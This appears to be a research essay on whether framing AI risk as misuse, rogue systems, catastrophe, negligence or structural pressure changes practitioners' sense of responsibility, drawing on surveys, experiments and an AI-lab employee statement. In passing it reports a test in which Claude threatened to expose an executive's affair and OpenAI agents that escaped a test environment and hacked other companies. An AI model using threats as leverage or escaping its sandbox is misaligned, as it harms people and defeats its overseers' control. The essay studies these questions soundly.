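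These accounts call for some caution, because engineers have a reason to present themselves as caring but powerless. Like the doctors who blamed their workload for a mistake, they may be right or may be making excuses. The man who resigned over the insurance software thought his profession had few excuses. He said software engineers could easily find other work, so they had "a responsibility to be sticks in the mud about ethics".

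IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey for the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half of the 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most developers said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. They may have felt powerless, or they may have regretted the harm but been unwilling to face the consequences of refusing.

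*Excuses, Excuses*, which reinterprets earlier studies of developers, argues that they see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong professional community to examine their choices. The surgeons Bosk studied had such a community, which met regularly to discuss deaths and complications. An engineer who gives an AI agent too much access may never have to explain the decision to anyone who would have chosen differently.

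### More awareness, but of what?

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on issues such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In studies published up to 2022, many developers had not thought of these issues as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work didn't raise them. Awareness has grown since then. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

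Companies have also made some of this work routine. Before 2023, a developer might come across a biased result by chance and mention it in casual conversation, but more teams now have a regular procedure for testing. Some employers count documentation in performance reviews, and practitioners there have kept up with this laborious work, which supports Drage and colleagues' point about incentives. However, many practitioners still lack training, support from their organizations and tools that suit their products.

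Practitioners can become more aware of responsible AI without feeling more responsible for it. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters, whether or not the work is one's own job. By this definition, an engineer who says that fairness is very important but that another team handles it counts as fully aware. That answer could become more common as specialist roles grow in number.

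The specialists' work has also changed. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracks jobs in what she calls the "Responsible Tech" workforce. Ethics-focused jobs, such as AI ethicist or algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of this workforce in 2021 to 8 percent by 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew rapidly. These figures are shares of one category of jobs and do not measure how responsible anyone feels. But they fit the Manchester engineers' complaint about box-ticking, and a company can comply with every rule without asking whether it should build the product.

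The review also shows why these questions remain open. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two were controlled experiments, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at work. There is therefore a lot of evidence about what practitioners say about responsibility, but very little about what would change it. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

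### Do malicious users and rogue machines appear?

If the misuse and rogue-system frames relieve practitioners of responsibility, we would expect some practitioners to use them to explain why a harm is not their concern. The table compares the five frames with the main reasons practitioners gave in the interviews.

| Who or what takes the responsibility | The reason | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
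| Lawmakers | Anything harmful enough would be illegal. (Orr and Davis; Nichol and colleagues) | None |
| The client or employer | They decide what the system is for. (Orr and Davis) | Structural |
| Someone else in the supply chain | A general-purpose part has no particular use until somebody adapts it. (Widder and Nafus) | Structural |
| Another role | Nobody has set aside time for this, or it needs a different expert. (Widder and Nafus; Nichol and colleagues) | Structural |
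| The professional user | The doctor makes the final decision. (Nichol and colleagues) | None |
| The user with bad intentions | The maker of a tool does not control what people do with it. (Orr and Davis; Widder and Nafus; Nichol and colleagues) | Misuse |
| The machine | It is too complicated for anyone to foresee every error. (Orr and Davis) | Rogue-system, in a weak form |

When practitioners mention misuse, they usually have in mind a paying customer, such as an army or an insurance company, and seldom a criminal or terrorist. One exception is the lead developer of the virtual-reality software, who worried that somebody might alter it to encourage suicide. He took some comfort from how difficult that would be.

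Practitioners blame rogue systems even less often. When Orr and Davis's participants held machines responsible, they meant mistakes and unpredictable learning, not an AI system working against its makers. The more common excuses are about law, clients, job descriptions and distance, none of which depend on the idea of a rogue AI.

Many companies also treat misuse as outside an engineer's job. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), ethics guidelines mostly cover how engineers build a system. By the time anyone applies them, a senior person has usually decided to build it for a particular client. Companies welcome engineers' efforts to improve the system, but not to control its use. Such a company would discourage its engineers from taking responsibility for misuse even if nobody there talked about terrorists.

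The organization of work therefore seems to explain more of these excuses than the misuse and rogue-system frames do, but there are three reasons for caution. The interviewers asked about ethics and fairness rather than catastrophes, which naturally leads people to talk about clients and rules. Most of the detailed interviews took place between 2019 and 2022, before companies widely used AI agents that act on their own. Very few participants came from the leading AI laboratories, where talk of rogue AI is most common. Only one of Widder and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked for a "Big Tech" company at the time.

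People may also be wrong about their own reasons, as Darley and Latané's students were. A practitioner who cites a client's instructions might have absorbed the idea that AI risk comes from villains, and so never thought of an ordinary client as a danger.

The work itself can also frame how practitioners see AI risk. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 developers, researchers, police officers and members of civil society groups about AI systems that help fight human trafficking. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because its members share a strong moral purpose, so indifference or the pursuit of profit cannot easily explain why they neglect some harms.

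The participants still disagreed about which problems required action. Investigators see trafficking as a crime that calls for evidence, support organizations as an injury to someone who needs protection, and companies checking their suppliers as a liability. As a result, they notice different failures. For instance, some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements by consenting sex workers. An investigator may regard a false match as a loss of accuracy, whereas a support worker may think first of the woman the police are about to question. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that developers addressed some concerns in the finished systems and narrowed, postponed or dropped others, depending on their professions and institutions.

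A practitioner's country may matter in a similar way. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to privacy laws.

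Practitioners who read an article about negligence in AI have already learned a description of the risk from their employer, their profession and the law. The article's description has to compete with this one, which they hear every working day.

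## Do researchers who fear an AI catastrophe feel more responsible, or less?

Few of the practitioners in the interviews worked at leading AI laboratories, and the interviewers seldom asked about catastrophe. Surveys have reached thousands of AI researchers, and several have asked how likely a catastrophe is. If the catastrophe and rogue-system frames relieve practitioners of responsibility, the researchers who fear disaster most should feel least responsible for preventing it. Testing this would require asking the same people how much they fear a catastrophe and how responsible they feel for preventing it, and none of the large surveys has compared those two answers.

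### Who should answer for AI?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, comes closest to answering this question. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable replies. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

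This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who took it as a sign that researchers want to take responsibility. But the question was about "the people who create AI systems", and 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. A professor of machine learning theory could agree while thinking of engineers at Google. An engineer at Google could also agree that courts should make developers pay for harm, yet feel no responsibility for a product their own team released.

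The researchers also asked survey respondents to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted 3,718 written answers. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). "Misuse" here meant incorrect or inappropriate use, so it included honest mistakes. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that respondents who gave such answers treat the technology and its creators as neutral and see the problem as how people use it. Critics of the misuse frame make the same complaint.

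The other frames were rarer. About 3 percent of answers concerned existential risk, and 4 percent concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Another 3 percent mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users, the closest category to the negligence frame. Concentration of power (4 percent) and the profit motive (3 percent) fit the structural frame. However, the question allowed only one main worry, so the existential risk figure excludes anyone who feared extinction slightly less than misinformation.

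Some answers in the malicious-use category also blamed the industry. One respondent was worried about what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI far short of superintelligence, rather than about a superintelligent AI going rogue. A researcher who thinks corporations will misuse AI may work for one or train students who will.

The published totals do not show whether people with a particular worry were more or less likely to hold creators responsible. The researchers who worried about users could all be in the third who did not agree that creators should be held responsible, or all in the two thirds who did. The London team has both answers from each respondent and could compare them. Only about 125 people gave existential risk as their main worry, so the comparison could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

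The team did compare people's worries with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. The 51 percent who thought so were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who feared extinction were not necessarily the ones who wanted fast development. But a belief in inevitability could explain how someone might fear a catastrophe without feeling responsible for preventing it. A researcher who expects superhuman AI to arrive regardless can argue, as many of the British biologists did, that refusing the work would change nothing.

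The team's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers and members of the public differed on who should keep the use of AI safe. Researchers also preferred to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in decisions about using AI than in decisions about developing it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers hold scientists responsible for research and society responsible for how people use it. Many of the engineers in the interviews divided responsibility similarly.

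### Surveys about the size of the risk

Most other surveys have asked how researchers see the risks or what they want the field to do. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise several of them. In 2025 Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and reported that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. The same year, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the public, wanted more government regulation.

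In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This question came a little closer to measuring a sense of duty, but a researcher could choose the cautious answer without thinking that their own work needed to change.

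The best-known older survey, from 2023, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. MIRI used the results in its comparison with oil refineries. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as experts with a special ability to predict the future. The question may also have encouraged respondents to think of extinction as they would an earthquake, even though some of them do work that could contribute to it. A high estimate shows that a researcher takes the danger seriously, but doesn't show who the researcher thinks is responsible for preventing it.

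Two years earlier, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported on a survey of 524 machine learning researchers. A strong majority wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Someone who held this opinion about the field as a whole could still expect other people to do the research.

Self-selection affects all of these surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey. She suspects such surveys attract people who receive less email or are eager to be heard. In the London survey, only about 4 percent of the people invited gave usable answers. Researchers who already think a lot about responsibility may be more willing to answer questions about it, so the true share who would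 hold AI's creators responsible could be well below two thirds.

### Experts hold developers responsible under every frame

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's between rounds. It ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 AI risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). They were asked to consider how far each actor ought to lead efforts against the risk, had the skills and resources to do so, and contributed to the harm.

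For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received high ratings, while members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3. One expert explained that developers choose a model's design and default settings. Another disagreed, at least for discrimination, arguing that if the law held knife makers more responsible than users for knife crime, the makers would end up making blunt knives. The engineer who compared AI developers to gun makers had reasoned similarly.

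For *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team later read public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They recorded which of these risks each company acknowledged, even if it described no response. Thirty-two percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Whether a company acknowledged a risk had no apparent relationship to how responsible the experts considered its type of business for that risk.

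The table matches each frame with the closest risk in the two studies. The last column covers the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies.

| Frame | Closest risk | Experts' average rating of developers' responsibility, out of 5 | Large developers that acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 4.8 | 8 of 13 |
| Rogue-system | AI acting against human goals or values | 4.9 | 2 of 13 |
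| Catastrophe | AI with dangerous capabilities | 4.9 | 4 of 13 |
| Negligence | AI that performs unreliably | 4.7 | 6 of 13 |
| Structural | Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 4.8 | 0 of 13 |

The match is rough, especially for negligence, because an AI system can be unreliable even if its developers were careful. Still, the experts' ratings hardly vary between rows. They gave developers almost the highest possible rating even when the harm came from a malicious person. For 18 of the 24 risks, they also saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody took further precautions. On this evidence, experts do not excuse developers when AI risk is framed as misuse, a rogue system or a catastrophe. This counts against the first step of the chain, at least for people who have studied the subject.

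However, the experts were mostly judging someone else. Only nine of them, or 4 percent of those who named their type of employer, worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced systems. They also rated whole organizations. The study defines a developer as an "entity" that creates general-purpose models, so an engineer who works there could agree that the company is responsible but believe that a colleague in another department handles the problem. The Delphi report warns that responsibility shared among many actors can end up belonging to none of them, which is known as the problem of many hands.

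The companies' acknowledgements fit the argument about framing somewhat better. Large developers acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, where the culprit is usually an outsider, much more often than AI that acts against human goals. None acknowledged the danger of racing with competitors, which would have implicated the company itself. But 11 of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, where the fault often lies in the developer's own data or design. Discrimination was also the risk the 100 largest companies acknowledged most often.

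Acknowledging a risk is also different from accepting responsibility for it. In its 2025 annual report, the chip maker NVIDIA warned that AI products might show unintended bias, but added that the training data might come from third parties. The cosmetics company L'Oréal describes in its code of ethics a tool that works less well on some skin tones, and reminds employees that they must not discriminate against customers. The study counts both statements as acknowledgements, although only L'Oréal's gives employees an instruction.

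The study covered only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Public documents are also weak evidence of what individual engineers believe, especially when lawyers have written them for investors. An engineer may worry a great deal about AI risks even if their company discloses none, or may never have read the long list their company published.

### The employees who asked for a way to slow down

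The strongest counterexample to the argument is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of the leading AI laboratories published on July 28. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then advance faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

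The statement's website listed 1,171 signers at one point, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and many researchers without senior titles.

Several of the signers used the catastrophe and rogue-system frames. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. His decision to sign suggests that these frames don't reliably make practitioners see the danger as someone else's concern.

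Some signers also connected the danger to their own work. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their comments. A Google DeepMind researcher called Xerxes said he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but now "kind of" wished it were harder. Penington connected success at work with the danger without accusing anyone of carelessness, and so took the second step of the chain without the negligence frame.

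Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, combined two of the frames. He did not know whether AI development would ever need to slow down, but wrote that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". Practitioners may find a warning about catastrophe harder to dismiss if it includes a specific duty, such as planning for a slowdown, than if it mentions only the size of the disaster.

### Taking responsibility or handing it to the government?

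The signers did not promise to change their own work, so an engineer could sign and continue making models more powerful. They asked the government to act, explaining that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is the structural frame, which blames no particular company or person. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

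Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. If the comparison is accurate, a company that stopped alone would lose its position without making the world much safer.

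In that case, asking the government for help may be responsible. Darley and Latané's students helped by reporting the seizure, and nobody expected them to treat it themselves. One OpenAI employee similarly praised the statement for asking the government to do something that the laboratories could not do alone.

The comparison has limits, because the students had not caused the seizure, while the signers help to build the technology they are worried about. The signers could also do some things without the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. A company can also stop some work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into other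 companies. OpenAI disclosed the incident a week before the statement appeared, so some people may have signed because of that failure and not because of any general description of AI risk.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to how the signers described the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a fairly small or a very large chance of destroying civilization, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts were as divided about its safety. The bridge's engineers, he said, would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" presented AI as a good thing that needed a little extra care. Mowshowitz found parts of this criticism too harsh. He argued that the statement was deliberately vague so that people could sign it without agreeing about how bad the risks were or whether it was time to slow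 down.

The vague wording makes the signatures harder to interpret. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction but did not ask any particular person or organization to act. *Pacing the Frontier* asked a particular government to act but did not mention extinction. Some of its signers fear extinction, but others may have signed because having a plan seemed sensible, so the signatures cannot be used to count the people who accept the catastrophe frame.

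Signing was also less risky than some other protests, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The employees were worried about what a customer might do, which fits the misuse frame, but they treated their employers as responsible for the decision. They also asked those employers to risk losing business, so their letter is better evidence of willingness to challenge an employer than *Pacing the Frontier* is.

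### Who signed, and who did not

About 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it appeared. Andrew Trask's count, which Mowshowitz quotes, puts the share at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so they are approximate. If the totals include sales, law and other departments, the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

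The other 96 percent may have disagreed with the request, worried about their careers or not yet heard of it. Some may fear a catastrophe as much as Gao does but feel no duty to act. The claim that framing AI risk as a catastrophe makes people feel less responsible is mainly about this last group, and a list of signatures contains no information about them. The signatures can show that fear and a sense of responsibility sometimes go together, but not how often.

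The high share of signers at Anthropic doesn't necessarily show that fear of catastrophe makes people feel more responsible. Its employees probably hear about catastrophe often, because its chief executive talks openly about the danger. But people who already feel responsible for AI safety may choose to work there, and employees may find it easier to sign something their chief executive has signed.

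Feeling responsible could also cause fear, because someone who already feels responsible may spend more time learning about the worst outcomes. Xerxes's account suggests that he believed in the danger before he felt responsible, but he is one person remembering his own reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same practitioners several times, preferably starting before those practitioners join an AI company.

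### Which warnings do researchers find convincing?

A warning about catastrophe is unlikely to make practitioners feel responsible if they don't believe it. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers how much they liked, agreed with and learned from a selection of introductory texts on AI risk. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they report that the researchers preferred texts aimed at people in their own field, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. An essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best, and one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about power-seeking AI systems did worst.

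The study had only 28 readers, and another group might well have ranked the texts differently. The texts also differed in author, length and subject, so the results cannot show which of these the readers responded to. Gates and Burns were studying persuasion and did not measure whether anyone felt more responsible afterwards.

Technical texts might make practitioners feel more responsible, because a warning from a colleague about familiar methods is harder to dismiss as science fiction. But such texts may also appeal to researchers because they present the danger as an interesting unsolved problem, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did.

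## Has changing the description been shown to change anyone's sense of responsibility?

A framing experiment gives randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same thing, whereas Gates and Burns compared whole texts. The experiments on AI have mostly involved members of the public and mostly measured trust or worry. In studies outside AI, rewording a news story has changed whom people blame, and changing a word on a sign has changed what hospital staff do.

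### Describing AI as if it were a person

The rogue-system frame may relieve developers of responsibility partly through its grammar. "The model made a decision" mentions no people, unlike "the company used the model to make a decision." *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences in wording affect readers.

The researchers recruited American adults online and gave most of them seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. Half of these readers got a version that described the AI in human terms. For example, it called recommendation systems "smart engines" that influence what people buy, while the plain version called them sets of algorithms that companies use to influence what people buy.

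Before and after reading, participants considered short cases in which using AI led to harm. They ranked the user, the system's developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer had a life-threatening reaction. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers of the 815 people who passed a reading test.

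Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be if the wording had no effect with how likely they would be if it had one. A factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the results were six times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Hou and colleagues treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence.

With both technologies combined, the factors in favour of no effect were 6.7 for the user's responsibility, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI system's. Describing AI as if it were a person therefore did not noticeably shift responsibility from developers to the machine. The evidence for no effect was weaker for each technology separately. An effect too small for this experiment to detect could still matter if people read such descriptions every day.

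### An alarming text

Another 97 participants read three articles about the dangers of AI. One was an excerpt from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Another described tests in which Anthropic's model Claude, in a simulated company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The third was about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology. Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, an excuse that was also common in Dando and Rappert's seminars with biologists.

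These articles combine the catastrophe and rogue-system frames, so they test the argument about framing more closely than the other texts do. After reading them, participants rated AI's effect on society 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale (Bayes factor about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked the responsibility of users (Bayes factor 4.8) and developers (3.3), and was inconclusive for the AI system. This suggests that a text can make people more worried about AI without changing whom they hold responsible.

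This result is less secure than the comparison of wordings because it has no control group. Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, but used different cases each time to avoid repetition, so the change of cases could have hidden a change in opinion. The other four groups provide a rough check, since developers' average rank moved by no more than about 0.05 places in any of the five groups.

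Ranking also measures only relative responsibility, so a reader who came to think that developers, users and the AI system were all more responsible than before could give the same ranking. In every group, participants on average ranked the user as most responsible and the developer second, perhaps because many of the cases involved a user who had failed to check an answer or meant to cause harm.

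The experiment provides the least evidence about practitioners, because Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI. Participants also read everything in a single session. None of the texts was designed to present AI risk as the result of carelessness, so the negligence frame remains untested.

### Trust and worry

An earlier experiment also found that human-like wording made little difference overall. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two apps for diagnosing health problems, and described only one product in each pair in human-like terms. They asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust more. When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

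The wording seemed to matter for some products. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants, but in one of the two rounds they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Participants' knowledge of computers made no difference. However, trusting a product is different from holding its makers responsible, and a person could do both.

Researchers have tested the catastrophe frame more thoroughly, but again not for its effect on responsibility. Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or the benefits of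 AI, while a control group saw no headlines.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

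*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, but leaves open whether such stories affect funding and regulators' attention. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may worry about both extinction and bias while the company's plans leave time to work on only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi's main results also did not concern responsibility, so an engineer might worry about both dangers without feeling responsible for either.

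In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) focused on getting the public to act. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when warnings describe closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If practitioners respond similarly, a specific and familiar harm may worry them more than extinction, but they would still have to connect it with their own work.

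### Where wording did change blame

Experiments with news stories about car crashes provide better evidence that a description can change who gets blamed. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a guide for journalists, describes a 2019 experiment by Tara Goddard and colleagues. Each of the 999 participants read one of three news stories about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian.

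The first story was typical of local news. It called the event an "accident", said that a car had struck the man, and mentioned his dark clothing. The second called it a "crash", said that a driver had hit him, and left out the clothing. The third was like the second but added that this was the eighth pedestrian death in the city that year and that the street had fast traffic and too few street lights.

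Readers of the second story put 30 percent less blame on the pedestrian than readers of the first. According to Hannigan's Rutgers University summary, *Research* (2021), the third story moved blame from the pedestrian to the road and made readers more likely to support lower speed limits and safer streets.

von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. Readers divided 100 percent of the responsibility between the driver, the pedestrian and anything else they thought had contributed.

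| Version of the story | Driver | Pedestrian | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical news wording | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject, with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

A reworded second version of the story moved between four and five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The change was larger with a third version, which also mentioned the lack of a crossing and the frequent speeding on that street, and dropped a statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. The share of readers who wanted no penalty for the driver fell from 22 percent with the typical wording to 18 percent with the second version and 12 percent with the third.

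These results support the first step of the chain, that framing affects whom people blame. They also complicate the idea that context excuses individuals, because German readers of the third story blamed both the road and the driver more. Context that includes evidence against a person can evidently lead readers to blame that person more. A structural account of AI risk might likewise increase blame on engineers if it described both the pressure they were under and what they did in response.

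Neither experiment can settle the dispute between Krueger and his critics over the word "accident", because the researchers changed several things at once. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite a 1999 study by Girasek which suggests that the English word may have less effect than official style guides assume on whether people think an event was preventable.

Wording may have mattered more for crashes than for AI because the crash readers judged the event they had just read about, while Hou's participants read general articles about a technology and then assigned responsibility in unrelated cases. If this explains the difference, a careful report of one AI failure could affect blame more than general talk about "rogue" systems or "misuse".

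### A sign that changed what staff did

Wachter had complained that doctors blamed the system when they failed to wash their hands. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested whether a different message could change hand-washing behaviour. They suspected that warnings about staff's own health would not work well, because doctors and nurses often handle germs without getting ill and come to feel immune.

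Researchers put one of three signs above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One said "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients". The third, written by the hospital's managers, said "Gel in, wash out." Cleaning staff who did not know the purpose of the experiment weighed the dispensers' bags to measure how much soap and gel people used in the two weeks before and after the signs went up.

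The share of dispenser contents used rose from 37 to 54 percent where the sign mentioned patients and hardly changed under the other two signs. Patients might have used the dispensers too, so Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment nine months later in eight other units of the hospital. Trained observers secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient. The rate rose from 81 to 89 percent in units with the patient sign and stayed at 80 percent in units with the other sign.

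This is the best experimental evidence that a small change in a description can alter what practitioners do at work. But each test ended two weeks after the signs went up, and such improvements often fade. The second experiment also compared only four units with four others, so an unrelated event in one unit could have affected the result.

Grant and Hofmann also measured only what staff did, not whether they felt more responsible. The patient sign may have made staff feel a duty, or it may have reminded them of somebody who could get hurt. Both signs about disease addressed the person at the dispenser but named different victims. The frames used for AI risk differ mainly in the culprit, and changing the culprit might not work as well. But the result does support the suggestion from Milgram's experiments that people take more care when they can picture who might suffer.

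### A code of ethics that changed nothing

Professional bodies often try to make people feel responsible by telling them their duties. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, publishes a code of ethics for this purpose. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 105 professional software developers and 63 students.

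Participants imagined they had joined a company as a lead developer. Half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. The other half read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 difficult situations, most of which the researchers had adapted from developers' questions on an online forum.

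The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, among either professionals or students. But the control group had also read about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed statement of duties with a vague one. It was also too small to detect a modest effect. In a case about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular answer, compared with 50 percent of those who did not, but even this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

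In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, participants were asked whether they would write software that evades a test. Forty-two of the 105 professionals and 12 of the 63 students said they would. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they had recognised the scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect their own choices with a well-known case. This would favour a negligence frame that describes particular acts. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and those who had refused may have been more inclined to mention the scandal.

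### Blaming the engineer and blaming oneself

The crash experiments and Hou's experiment measured how people judge somebody else, but the argument about AI is about how practitioners judge themselves. A description could affect these two judgments in opposite ways. An engineer who reads about a careless colleague may blame that colleague more and feel reassured by the contrast. Measuring only blame would make the negligence frame look successful, even though the engineer felt less responsible than before.

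People also give circumstances more weight when they judge themselves than when they judge others, as in the car-accident experiment in *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence*. A report that mentions a tight deadline might therefore do little to excuse the engineer it describes, but it might remind readers of their own deadlines and lead them to judge themselves less harshly.

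People can also take more care without blaming themselves. The staff who washed their hands more often did not have to think they had infected anyone. An engineer may start testing backups without feeling guilty about the years she didn't. Conversely, someone can feel terrible about a failure and still assume that preventing the next one is the security team's job.

### The missing experiment

Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of responsible AI practitioners. None of the experiments described here gave practitioners different accounts of AI risk and then measured both how responsible they felt and what they did, though such an experiment would not be hard to design.

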